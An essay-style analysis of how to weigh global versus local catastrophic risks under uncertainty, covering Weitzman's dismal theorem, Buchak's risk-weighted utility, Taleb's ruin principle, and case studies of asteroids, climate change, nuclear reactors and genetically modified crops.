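Local harms can also leave little evidence. If a dam has stood for forty years without failing, its own record rules out only a risk above 7.5 percent a year. Engineers can estimate the risk much more precisely by studying thousands of similar dams, but not if the design is new. People living beside an unusual volcano, or working with a chemical that only one factory uses, may have no comparable cases to learn from. If a country does not register most deaths, even a large epidemic can pass without anyone knowing how many people it killed.

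Some global quantities, however, are well understood, including the orbits of most large asteroids and the planet's average temperature. A global average can also be easier to predict than conditions in one place. Ord and colleagues note that a climate model may be adequate for global temperature and rainfall, but not for the local changes that will determine how well future people live.

The strength of evidence about a hazard depends on how many comparable cases people can study, and whether they have tested the theory that fills the gaps. Evidence about local hazards is usually stronger because similar dams, factories and towns exist elsewhere. If a hazard can only strike the whole world at once, people have only one case at a time to study. Premise 3 is therefore a good generalisation with many exceptions. Whether weak evidence should make people more cautious is a separate question,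 which more data on dams or asteroids cannot answer.

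## How much weight to give an extreme harm whose probability is poorly known

Suppose the inhabitants of world B don't know whether the yearly risk of their shared disaster is 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, and think the two equally likely. The average is 1 percent, so the expected loss in the coming year is still eight million deaths, the same as if they knew the risk was 1 percent. But their chance of avoiding the disaster for a century is higher than if they knew that. At a known risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of a hundred years without disaster is 37 percent. It is 90 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent and 15 percent if the yearly risk is 1.9 percent, for an average of about 53 percent.

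Uncertainty about how often a disaster happens is therefore no general reason to give it more weight, but uncertainty about how large it could be is often a reason to do so.

### How an unknown spread fattens the tail

A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail. If losses follow one with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (or spread) of 1, the chance of a loss above 5 is about 1 in 3.5 million.

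Now suppose nobody knows the spread, which could be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability and so is still 1 on average. A loss above 5 is practically impossible if the spread is 0.5, but has a probability of about 1 in 2,300 if the spread is 1.5. The average of the two probabilities is about 1 in 4,700, roughly 750 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the wider curve.

With only two possible spreads, the far tail is still thin. But if people have to estimate the spread from past observations and can't rule out any value, the normal distribution is replaced by the Student-t, which has a fat tail that gets fatter with fewer observations. With ten observations, the standard version of the curve puts the chance of a loss above 5 at about 1 in 2,700. With a hundred, the chance is about 1 in 800,000. More data greatly lowers the estimated chance of moderately extreme losses. But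 far enough out, the Student-t gives higher probabilities than the normal curve no matter how many observations there are.

So whether the tail is fat depends on whether people know anything that limits the spread. Engineers, for example, may know that a dam cannot release more water than its reservoir holds. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argues that nobody has comparable knowledge about the damage from climate change, because past experience contains few extreme cases.

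### The dismal theorem

Weitzman asks how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption to people living about two centuries from now. The answer depends on how poor those people might be.

1. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, after subtracting the damage from climate change.
2. An extra unit is worth more to poorer people. Economists often set its value at 1/C², so someone with half as much values it four times as highly.
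3. Nobody knows C. If its logarithm, ln C, follows a normal distribution with an unknown spread, people have to use a Student-t instead.
4. Multiply the value of an extra unit at each level of C by the probability of that level, and add up the results.

The table shows how much three very bad outcomes contribute to the sum when the average ln C is 0 and the scale is 1. The last two columns give the value of an extra unit multiplied by the height of the probability curve.

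| Fall in ln C | Consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Contribution, normal | Contribution, Student-t (ten observations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 22,000 | 0.03 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 490 million | practically zero | 720 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | practically zero | 470 million |

Under the normal curve, probability falls faster than value rises, and the sum is about 7.4. Under the Student-t, probability falls too slowly to offset the rise in value, so each worse outcome adds more than the last and the sum is infinite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means people should give up everything they have to avoid the worst outcomes.

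In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, a reply to critics, Weitzman (2009) says that nobody would pay an infinite amount to remove the tail. To get a finite answer, he limits the loss by placing a value on preserving civilisation or the natural world as a whole, similar to the value governments place on preventing one death. The result depends heavily on this limit, which nobody knows how to set.

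To show that the problem is practical, Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. After adding gases that thawing soils might release, he estimated about a 5 percent chance of warming by more than 10°C and about a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures wildly uncertain, and they now look too high. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the very likely range at 2 to 5°C, although that range leaves out some of the slow feedbacks he had added.

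### Nordhaus's objections

The economist William Nordhaus (2010) argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions about uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. The table supports him. A fall of 5 in ln C leaves each person with 0.7 percent of today's consumption, which is too little to live on. The infinite sum comes from far lower levels of consumption, at which people would already have starved. If the worst possible outcome is that everyone dies, the loss is very large but finite.

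Weitzman replies that removing the infinity does not remove the problem, because the result then depends on exactly how one changes the formula for value, cuts off the tail or limits the loss. In the example, the sum is several hundred thousand times larger if it stops at a fall of 20 instead of 10. He adds that Nordhaus's model of climate policy uses the same kind of formula for value, so if the formula is unreliable in extreme cases, Nordhaus's results are in doubt too.

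*Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) summarises a further objection from Nordhaus, who thinks a catastrophe would require three unlikely things to happen together. The climate would have to be unusually sensitive to greenhouse gases, the damage from warming would have to be unusually high, and governments would have to ignore the signs of danger. If governments heed those signs, they can change course before the worst happens.

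Weitzman replies that the climate responds too slowly for this to be a safe assumption. By his rough figures, about 70 percent of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after 10 years, 35 percent after a century and 20 percent after a thousand years. "Wait and see" works well for smog, which clears soon after emissions stop, but much less well for carbon dioxide.

Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about how to combine studies. Weitzman treated the 22 studies as different models, any of which might be right, and averaged their probabilities. Nordhaus preferred to treat them as repeated measurements of one quantity, which gives a thinner tail. Weitzman accepted that this might reduce a 5 percent chance of very high warming to 2 percent, but still found 2 percent disturbing.

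Averaging is usually the better method for deciding what to do. Rendall adapts an example of Weitzman's in which two advisers estimate the yearly chance of a fire in a house, one at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000. The owner thinks the first has a 60 percent chance of being right and the second 40 percent. Insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 after a fire.

0.6 × 0.0001 × $500,000 + 0.4 × 0.001 × $500,000 = $30 + $200 = $230

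The owner should buy the insurance, even though the adviser who is more likely to be right would value it at only $50. Someone who follows only the most plausible theory of a danger will often give that danger too little weight.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than their particular mathematical form. His basic idea survives Nordhaus's criticism. If nobody can put an upper bound on a possible loss, a calculation that leaves out the far tail may leave out most of what matters. But a government cannot work out from the theorem how much to spend.

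### Uncertainty and the catastrophe threshold

Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, uses uncertainty to assess whether climate change counts as a global catastrophic risk. All definitions of such a risk set some minimum severity. Baum argues that a wider range of possible outcomes makes it more likely that some exceed that minimum.

With a threshold of 10 percent of humanity, a hazard that will certainly kill 3 percent doesn't qualify. A hazard with a 20 percent chance of killing 15 percent and an 80 percent chance of killing nobody does, even though its expected loss is the same.

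The argument works only if the best estimate is below the threshold. A hazard that will certainly kill 12 percent is certain to pass the threshold, but if it might instead kill 4 percent or 20 percent with equal probability, the chance falls to 50 percent. Baum acknowledges that the extra uncertainty may all concern milder outcomes. He also suggests requiring a minimum probability, because many probability distributions give any event a tiny chance of passing the threshold.

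Baum thinks people should regard a hazard as a global catastrophic risk until they can show that it is not one. He criticises the philosopher Toby Ord for defining existential catastrophe in a way that has the opposite effect. Ord considers a world 20°C warmer, where people could still survive the heat in some coastal and mountain regions, and finds it hard to see how heat stress could be an existential risk. Baum replies that survival would be possible but not certain. This is a good reason to keep studying extreme warming. But classifying a hazard doesn't determine how much weight to give it, since the two hazards that kill 3 percent on average have the same expected loss.

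### When weak evidence lowers the weight

Weak evidence can also be a reason to discount an alarming estimate. Suppose that hazards of a certain kind cause 10,000 expected deaths a year on average, with a spread of 10,000. This is the prior, meaning what people believe before they see new evidence. A report then claims that a newly discovered hazard of this kind causes 110,000. If both the prior and the report's errors follow normal distributions, the best estimate lies between the two figures:

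best estimate = prior average + w × (report − prior average)

w = prior spread² / (prior spread² + error spread²)

The result depends on how accurate such reports usually are.

| Typical error in the report | w | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths | 0.5 | 60,000 |
| 30,000 deaths | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 deaths | 0.01 | 11,000 |

Statisticians call this shrinkage. An extremely noisy report should hardly change what people believe, however frightening it is. Shrinkage pulls low estimates up as well as high ones down. If the report with the largest error had claimed that the hazard was harmless, the best estimate would still be about 9,900 deaths. Model error similarly raises the best estimate of a risk reported as one in a billion.

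Extreme estimates shrink very little under a fat-tailed prior. Suppose the prior is a power law with an exponent of 0.6, similar to the tails that researchers have fitted to wars and epidemics, and the report's typical error is 10,000. The best estimate is then about 108,500, compared with 60,000 under the normal prior. A hazard that kills 110,000 people would be extraordinary under the normal prior, so an error in the report is a likely explanation. Under the power law, such hazards are uncommon but unsurprising.

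This assumes that the report's errors have a thin tail. If wildly wrong reports are more common than truly enormous hazards, the best estimate moves back towards the prior. A fat-tailed prior is therefore reasonable for the size of the next epidemic, because many epidemics have been measured against death records. It is less reasonable for a speculative danger that has never occurred, because people have often wrongly predicted the end of the world.

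### Tiny chances of vast harm

Shrinkage matters most when someone claims that a harm is almost unimaginably large. Bostrom, for example, took an estimate that future civilisation might support 10⁵² human lives and gave it only a 1 percent chance of being correct. He then considered reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying the three numbers gives

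10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

On this reasoning, people should give up saving everyone now alive in exchange for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) considers this choice permissible but not obligatory.

Tarsney proposes a weaker rule than maximising expected value, which is that a rational person should never choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. By itself, this rule settles few choices. But people who care about the total value in the world are very uncertain how much there will be whatever they do, and Tarsney proves that enough of this uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value dominant. Dominance is harder to achieve when the higher expected value comes from a minuscule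 chance of a vast benefit, so the rule can require people to take ordinary good risks while letting them refuse the most extreme ones.

A simpler answer is to ignore any probability below some limit. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) objects that every such limit is arbitrary. Such a limit also gives different answers depending on how one describes the danger. If the limit is 1 in a million, a government would have to consider a 1-in-100,000 danger, but could ignore it after dividing it into twenty causes with a probability of 1 in 2 million each.

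Munthe worries that existential risks could absorb all of humanity's resources. Because the harm is so great, it always seems worth spending more to find out whether a danger is real. He compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it rational to try to believe in God. He insists that precaution has drawbacks, including its direct cost, the risks it creates and the benefits it delays. He considers two ways to justify a limit on how much we should sacrifice for precaution, and finds the one that appeals to practical reasons slightly more promising than the purely theoretical one.

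A better protection is to demand more evidence for larger claims, because the size of a claim is not evidence that it is correct. If someone makes a threat ten times larger without new evidence, and it becomes more than ten times less believable, its expected harm goes down. Credibility may not fall this quickly, for example if the prior is fat-tailed.

### Three rules applied to one choice

People who agree on all the probabilities may still disagree about what to do. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2019) compares two climate policies by their effects on future people. She measures each outcome by its utility, a number for how good or bad it is, and assigns a catastrophe a utility of −10,000.

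An industrious policy allows unlimited emissions. It has a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and otherwise gives a utility of 500. A precautionary policy limits emissions, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 1 percent but gives a utility of 0 if no catastrophe occurs. The table adds a third policy, not in Buchak's example, that removes the danger at a guaranteed loss of 400.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Utility otherwise | Expected utility | Worst outcome | Buchak's weighting |
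|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious | 5% | 500 | **−25** | −10,000 | −764 |
| Precautionary | 1% | 0 | −100 | −10,000 | **−248** |
| Complete safety | 0% | −400 | −400 | **−400** | −400 |

Anyone who minimises expected loss chooses the industrious policy. Its better results in 95 percent of cases slightly outweigh its higher risk of catastrophe.

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It favours complete safety here but ranks Buchak's two original policies equally, because they have the same worst outcome. It is appealing because it doesn't need probabilities, so people can use it under deep uncertainty. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends it only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have unacceptable results. Sunstein, who rejects broader versions of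 the precautionary principle, also thinks maximin can be appropriate when the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability.

Without such conditions, maximin is much too cautious. It would still require accepting a certain loss of 9,999, almost as bad as the catastrophe, to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of the catastrophe. Buchak rejects the rule because it gives no weight to the chance of a better outcome.

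Her own rule is a compromise. It starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of its probability p:

weighted utility = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person uses a lower r, such as p to the power of 2.5, which gives the worst 5 percent of outcomes about 12 percent of the weight. For the industrious policy, r(0.95) is about 0.88:

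−10,000 + 0.88 × 10,500 ≈ −764 (before rounding r)

The precautionary policy comes to −248, so it is the best of the three.

Buchak thinks reasonable people can have very different attitudes to risk. She argues that when people choose for someone whose attitude they don't know, they should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back don't work should ask the passengers before setting off anyway, but needn't ask before repairing the belts and arriving late. Future people cannot give permission, so today's governments should be cautious on their behalf.

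The seat belt example is persuasive because being late is a minor harm. It is less helpful when precaution would leave future people much poorer, since they could reasonably complain about that too. Buchak admits she cannot explain why taking too much risk for others should be worse than taking too little.

Her rule, however, gives a new reason to weigh global harms more heavily. Independent risks in many places average out, so a cautious attitude adds less to their weight. With the same function r, the eight million expected deaths a year count as about 14 million in world A and 20 million in world B. This attitude concerns how people weigh good and bad prospects. Unlike the catastrophe aversion that psychologists have looked for in surveys, it doesn't require that a death matter more because others die at the same time. But it can still lead someone to choose world A when every individual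 would be slightly safer in world B.

### The rule against any risk of ruin

Taleb and colleagues propose a stricter rule for a small class of dangers, which they identify by how far the harm can spread and by the tail of its distribution. If an action might cause ruin on a global scale, people should not take it unless they are nearly certain it is safe, and those who propose it must provide the proof. For everything else, ordinary risk management is enough. If the catastrophe in the climate example counted as ruin, only the policy of complete safety would satisfy the stricter rule.

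| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary rule applies |

Taleb and colleagues reject the criticism that their rule would forbid all risk, because the harm from a risk like crossing a road doesn't spread from one person to everyone else. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops but not to small amounts of nuclear energy.

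Their main argument is the one about repeated risks. If someone takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times, the chance of ruin is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent

After 50,000 repetitions, the probability is over 99 percent. This is a strong argument against judging each risk separately. A laboratory that considers only its next experiment may find the danger acceptable every time, even though the whole series is very dangerous.

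But permanent survival is still likely if the risk falls fast enough, even if it doesn't halve every year. If the chance of ruin in year n is 1 percent divided by n², the yearly risks add up to less than 1.7 percent over all future time. If it is 1 percent divided by n, ruin is eventually certain, but the chance of surviving a billion years is still about 81 percent.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever and is therefore infinitely bad. Any chance of it, multiplied by an infinite loss, outweighs every possible benefit. But the future of life on Earth is finite if the planet becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years. Treating ruin as infinitely bad also makes it impossible to compare precautions that carry risks of their own. Suppose humanity faces a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from a natural disease. A vaccine laboratory would reduce this to 1 in 100,000, but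 has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction by accident. The laboratory lowers the total risk, yet the expected loss is infinite whether or not it is built.

Without the laboratory: 100 in a million

With the laboratory: 10 + 1 = 11 in a million

Building the laboratory is plainly safer. But if extinction is infinitely bad, the expected loss is infinite whether or not the laboratory is built, so the calculation gives no reason to build it. Rendall makes the same point about climate policy. Cutting emissions could conceivably cause an economic depression, the rise of militarist governments and a nuclear war, so an infinite loss would count equally against cutting emissions and against not cutting them. If the loss is very large but finite, the probabilities matter again, and the more dangerous policy is the one more likely to end in disaster.

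Taleb and colleagues recognise that preventive measures can create new systemic risks. They prefer to remove the source of a danger, or to put barriers between places, rather than add another intervention. This is often sensible, but it doesn't help when the danger is natural or when removing its source is dangerous too. The climate scientist Judith Curry objects in a blog post that a global risk need not be a risk of ruin, and argues that climate change falls outside the rule. She is right about the distinction, whether or not she is right about climate change.

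A more workable rule would be to minimise the total probability of ruin, including the risks of the precautions. This would favour building the laboratory. But without exceptions, people would have to spend everything they have to reduce a one-in-a-trillion risk slightly, so the rule needs some limit on cost.

Taleb and colleagues also hold that greater uncertainty always increases the risk of ruin, so doubts about climate models should make people more cautious. Uncertainty about the size of shocks does increase that risk, as the example with the unknown spread showed, but uncertainty about a constant yearly risk can reduce it. In world B, this second kind of uncertainty raised the chance of a century without disaster from 37 to 53 percent.

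### Counting the same thing twice

Severity, extreme outcomes and weak evidence are overlapping reasons to give a harm more weight. Poor knowledge of how widely outcomes vary makes the tail of the probability distribution fatter, and extreme events are rare, so they leave few records to learn from. When links between regions let a disaster reach all of them, the disaster is also more severe because no unaffected region is left to help.

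A complete calculation of expected loss already accounts for severity, extreme outcomes and the quality of knowledge. With the illustrative figures for later hunger, disease and disorder, world B's expected loss rises from 8 million to 12 million deaths a year. Suppose an official doubles this figure because the harm is severe, again because it could be extreme and again because the evidence is weak. This gives 96 million, although the official has no new information. The 12 million already includes the later damage and the effect of all regions suffering together, and any uncertainty about the probability belongs in the average.

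Caution can also enter twice without anyone noticing. After fifty years without a disaster, the inhabitants of world B can only rule out a risk above about 6 percent a year. A careful scientist might report that upper bound instead of a best estimate. A careful minister, who takes it for a best estimate, might then apply Buchak's weighting:

(1 − 0.94²·⁵) × 800 million ≈ 115 million deaths a year

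This is about 14 times the true expected loss of 8 million, and nearly six times what Buchak's rule gives with the true risk of 1 percent. The scientist and the minister may each have had good reasons, but together they have been far more cautious than either intended. To avoid this, scientists can report the whole range of probabilities and let the people who make the decision choose how cautious to be.

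An extreme harm deserves extra weight when the original estimate left something out. A forecast based only on the average of past deaths may miss disasters larger than any on record, and one based on a single model leaves out the chance that the model is wrong. Correcting such an omission may multiply the expected loss many times. But each correction should replace the faulty part of the estimate, so once an estimate accounts for a fat tail, that tail is not a further reason for concern.

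## Whether the three features occur together: asteroids, climate change, reactors, modified crops and AI

The argument for giving global harms more weight than local ones is strongest for a hazard that could be severe worldwide, is prone to extreme outcomes and is poorly understood. Taleb and colleagues present these features as occurring together in a two-column table. Asteroids, climate change, nuclear reactors, genetically modified crops and advanced AI show how often they do.

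A hazard rates high on severity if a known mechanism could make it a global harm. It rates high on extremes if a shared cause, contagion or a fat tail could push total harm far above the average. Quality of knowledge needs two ratings, one for evidence about how often the hazard happens and one for evidence about how bad it would be, because people can know one without the other.

### Asteroids

An asteroid's size mostly determines whether its impact is a local or a global harm. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), an asteroid 50 to 140 metres across could destroy a city, and one between 140 metres and a kilometre could devastate a region or a continent. A larger one could change the global climate.

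Astronomers use simulations to estimate how often such impacts happen. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated five million objects larger than about 140 metres on realistic orbits over 150 years, and three hit the Earth.

Chance per object: 3 / (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 in a billion a year

Chance for all objects: 22,800 × 4 in a billion ≈ 9 in 100,000 a year

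The figure of 22,800 is the 10,502 objects known in mid-2023 divided by the share that surveys had probably found, about 46 percent. With only three hits, one fewer or one more would have changed the result to 6 or 12 in 100,000. Two other recent studies found 4 in 100,000, and most estimates since 1941 lie between 1 and 10 in 100,000.

*NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the whole near-Earth population, puts the rate of impacts by asteroids larger than a kilometre at one every 570,000 to 660,000 years. The counts in the table come from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025).

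| | Larger than 140 metres | Larger than 1 kilometre |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between impacts | 11,000 to 25,000 years | 570,000 to 660,000 years |
| Found by August 2025 | 11,373 | 874 |
| Estimated number still to find | 14,000 | 50 |
| Share found | 45% | 95% |

Other estimates of the share found differ slightly. The Global Challenges Foundation gives more than 96 percent for the largest class, and a NASA official quoted by The Washington Times (2026) in February gave about 40 percent for objects over 140 metres. Astronomers expect the new Rubin Observatory in Chile to raise the latter share to 70 percent, according to Space.com's *The powerful new Rubin Observatory just found 11,000 new asteroids*. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) counts 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, and 2,221 objects with a usually tiny chance of hitting the Earth.

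Finding an asteroid does not move it, but usually shows that it will miss. Nugent and colleagues note that no known object over 140 metres has a meaningful chance of impact, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from undiscovered ones. For asteroids over a kilometre, that leaves about 5 percent of the original risk:

1/600,000 × 50/924 ≈ 1 in 11 million a year

This assumes that the missing 50 are as likely to hit as the others were, and it leaves out comets from the outer solar system, which give much less warning.

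Knowledge is poorer at both ends of the size range. For objects larger than 10 metres, *NEOMOD 3* gives one impact every 40 years, while fireball records suggest one every 10 years. Either way, Parson's figure of more than one a year was far too high. For the largest impacts, the uncertainty is about consequences. Dust could block enough sunlight to stop photosynthesis, but Nugent and colleagues say models of such effects are hard to validate. Researchers rely on traces of ancient impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests.

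A large asteroid impact would be severe and extreme, but its frequency is better known than that of many local hazards, which makes it the clearest exception to premise 3.

### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers used a telescope in Chile to discover the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By 29 January 2025, astronomers had put its chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 at 1.3 percent. The estimate rose to 3.1 percent in February, then fell to 0.004 percent by 24 February.

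This rise and fall is normal for an asteroid that will miss. Suppose, as a simplified picture, that astronomers know only that it will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide:

Line of 1,000,000 km: 12,700 / 1,000,000 ≈ 1.3 percent

Line of 410,000 km: 12,700 / 410,000 ≈ 3.1 percent

Better observations shorten the line. While the Earth is still on it, the Earth takes up a larger share of the line and the estimated probability of impact rises, so a rise did not mean that the first estimate was careless. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the estimate drops almost to zero.

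The asteroid is about 60 metres across. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that an impact could have caused severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres away. That damage would have been local, but the places at risk stretched from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. No country on that path could tell from its own observations whether it was in danger, so observatories around the world pooled their measurements to find out.

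In June 2025 the asteroid still had a 4.3 percent chance of hitting the Moon, according to Strickland (2026) in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*. Astronomers had expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but two sets of observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 showed that it will pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 kilometres. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* describes how European and American teams planned and analysed the observations together. The new measurements rule out an impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century, according to Farnocchia (2026) in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*.

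The asteroid 2024 YR4 had none of the three features to a high degree. An impact would have caused local damage that would not have spread, and two months of observation nearly settled whether the asteroid would hit Earth. The threat still required worldwide cooperation, because nobody knew where the damage would occur.

### Climate change: why the global average is easier to project

Global temperature depends mainly on a balance between the heat the Earth absorbs and the heat it loses to space. Twice the pre-industrial amount of carbon dioxide traps roughly 3.9 extra watts per square metre. The planet then warms until it loses that much more:

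eventual warming = extra heat trapped / extra heat lost per degree of warming

3.9 / 1.3 = 3.0°C

The divisor is uncertain, largely because of clouds. If it is 0.8 instead of 1.3, the warming is 4.9°C, and if it is 1.9, the warming is 2.1°C. This range is wide, but all of it is warming. Winds and ocean currents matter less to the global average because they mostly move heat from one place to another.

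Regional rainfall depends directly on those winds. A model that puts a rain belt 300 kilometres too far north may get the world's total rainfall right, yet predict a drought for farmers who will have plenty of rain. Natural swings in rainfall from decade to decade are also larger in one region than across the globe, where wet and dry places partly offset each other. Climate models have disagreed for decades about whether parts of the Sahel, south of the Sahara, will become wetter or drier.

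So this part of the hazard reverses the usual order in premise 3. But whether people starve depends on local rain and heat, then on harvests, food prices and how governments respond, not directly on the global average. If researchers knew each of those four steps only to within a factor of two, the combined error could be as large as a factor of 16 (2⁴).

### How little is known about high warming and collapse

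In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers should directly study the worst outcomes of climate change, including famine, war and the breakdown of societies. Their definition of a global catastrophic risk, as reported by Baum, requires the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. This is far stricter than the 10 percent threshold.

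Later work suggests that the gap in research is real. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, cite text analyses which found that IPCC reports mention warming of at least 3°C less often than its probability would justify, and that the emphasis on lower temperatures seems to have grown over time. Beard and Kemp attribute this to the Paris Agreement's targets of 1.5 and 2°C, the difficulty of studying conditions outside past experience, scientists' fear of seeming alarmist, and a belief that frightening results make people give up.

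A shortage of studies does not make collapse likely. Baum describes serious disagreement among researchers. Some warn that climate tipping points would be catastrophic, while others call climate change "tough, but endurable". People have adapted to many kinds of weather, and deaths from floods, storms and droughts have fallen greatly over the past century as forecasts, transport and food aid improved. This is good evidence about moderate warming in a functioning world, but much weaker evidence about warming of 4 or 5°C, or about several regions losing their harvests together.

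Beard and Kemp also reject temperature as the only measure of danger. They think 3°C of warming might be manageable in a world with adaptive technology, trust and cooperation, but catastrophic in one already suffering from war and extreme inequality. This is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test, because even if civilisation collapsed at 3°C, people would disagree about how much of the collapse warming had caused.

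Attempts to cool the planet could make extreme outcomes more likely. One proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere every year. If a nuclear war stopped the spraying, the particles would fall out and the warming they had offset would return quickly, adding to the effects of the war. Beard and Kemp think this method would probably lower the risk in an average future but make the worst futures worse.

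Climate change has all three features. It affects the whole world, feedbacks and simultaneous crop failures could make the harm extreme, and evidence about the collapse of societies is weak. But well-tested physics explains why the planet is warming, so the uncertainty is about how much harm the warming will do.

### Nuclear reactors

Taleb and colleagues think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is suitable for small amounts of nuclear energy. Specialists have studied the risks of radiation and meltdowns extensively, and the damage from an accident would fall far short of global. But if the world used nuclear energy on a very large scale, they would worry about unseen risks and apply their precautionary rule. They also regard waste as a special problem because some of it stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years.

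The accident record supports classifying reactor accidents as local harms. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. A group led by UN agencies later projected up to 4,000 cancer deaths among the most exposed people, and estimates for Europe as a whole reach the tens of thousands. Fallout crossed many borders, but most of Europe continued to function and could help, so even Chernobyl was a local harm in the sense used here.

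Civil reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, severely damaged the cores of large power reactors.

3 / 20,000 ≈ 1 accident in 6,700 reactor-years

With about 440 reactors in operation, that would mean one such accident every 15 years. This estimate is considerably uncertain because three events are compatible with true rates from about 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 32,000. Reactors have also changed since 1986. Even so, the evidence is much better than it would be if the world had only one reactor.

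Losses from nuclear reactor accidents have a fat tail, since Chernobyl and Fukushima account for most of the damage. The hazard is still not global, because one reactor contains a limited amount of radioactive material and a meltdown in one country does not cause meltdowns in others.

A shared cause of failure could undermine the classification. Reactors need electricity for cooling even after they shut down, so a war or solar storm that disabled power grids for months could endanger many reactors at once. Copies of one design can also share a defect. In 2022, the French operator EDF kept a dozen reactors out of service because of known or suspected cracks of the same kind. France lost electricity production and nobody died, but a more dangerous defect could likewise affect many reactors built to a standard design.

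### The case against genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about genetically modified crops, which they think pose a systemic risk even in small amounts. They give four main reasons.

1. Modified plants can cross with wild ones, and nobody can then call the new genes back.
2. Almost everyone eats the products. By 2014, nearly 90 percent of maize and 94 percent of soybeans in the United States were genetically modified, and maize is an ingredient in many processed foods.
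3. Farmers grow the same variety over huge areas, which exposes the whole harvest to the same weakness.
4. Selective breeding introduces changes slowly, so a harmful variety tends to die out where it first appears. Genetic engineering can put an untested change into a large share of a crop within a few years.

They reject the reply that such crops are needed to prevent famine. They blame hunger mainly on bad economic and agricultural policy, and compare the famine argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They also deny that biologists' expertise settles the matter because, in their view, someone can know how a gene works without knowing the probability of an unforeseen effect on a whole ecosystem.

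They are right that a short record without disaster proves little. Farmers began planting modified crops widely in 1996. By the rule of three, thirty years without a global catastrophe only rule out a yearly risk above 10 percent:

3 / 30 = 0.10

There is also evidence that modified plants escape. Researchers have found herbicide-resistant oilseed rape growing wild along roads in North Dakota, including plants with two kinds of resistance that no company had sold together.

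### The evidence and criticism on the other side

*Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no convincing evidence that food from the modified crops then on sale was less safe than other food. The review committee compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten such food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where people ate much less of it, and found no differences that suggested the crops were causing disease. Comparisons of this kind would miss a small or slow effect. But they are possible because some places adopted the crops and others did not, and world B could never provide such evidence.

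The committee also found no conclusive link between the crops and environmental harm, although weeds and insects had evolved resistance and become a serious problem for farmers. Resistance has appeared in many places, but it leads to higher costs and lower yields, which are far less severe than ruin.

The argument by Taleb and colleagues requires modified crops or their genes to both spread and cause severe harm, but they give no mechanism that would combine the two. A gene for herbicide resistance helps a weed in a sprayed field but gives it no advantage in a forest. Maize can hardly spread without farmers because its seeds stay attached to the cob. Taleb and colleagues would reply, correctly, that nature is more complex than any model and that the danger may be one nobody has identified, but the same is true of many things they accept. Plant breeders have used radiation and chemicals to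 create more than 3,000 crop varieties with random mutations, and these have had no long evolutionary testing either.

Vaccines raise a similar difficulty. Taleb and colleagues exempt them because they see no systemic risk, yet billions of people may receive the same vaccine. If exposing most of humanity to one new product is enough to trigger the rule, the rule should cover vaccines. Otherwise, the health part of the argument against modified crops is much weaker, since people could stop eating a harmful variety once they discovered the problem.

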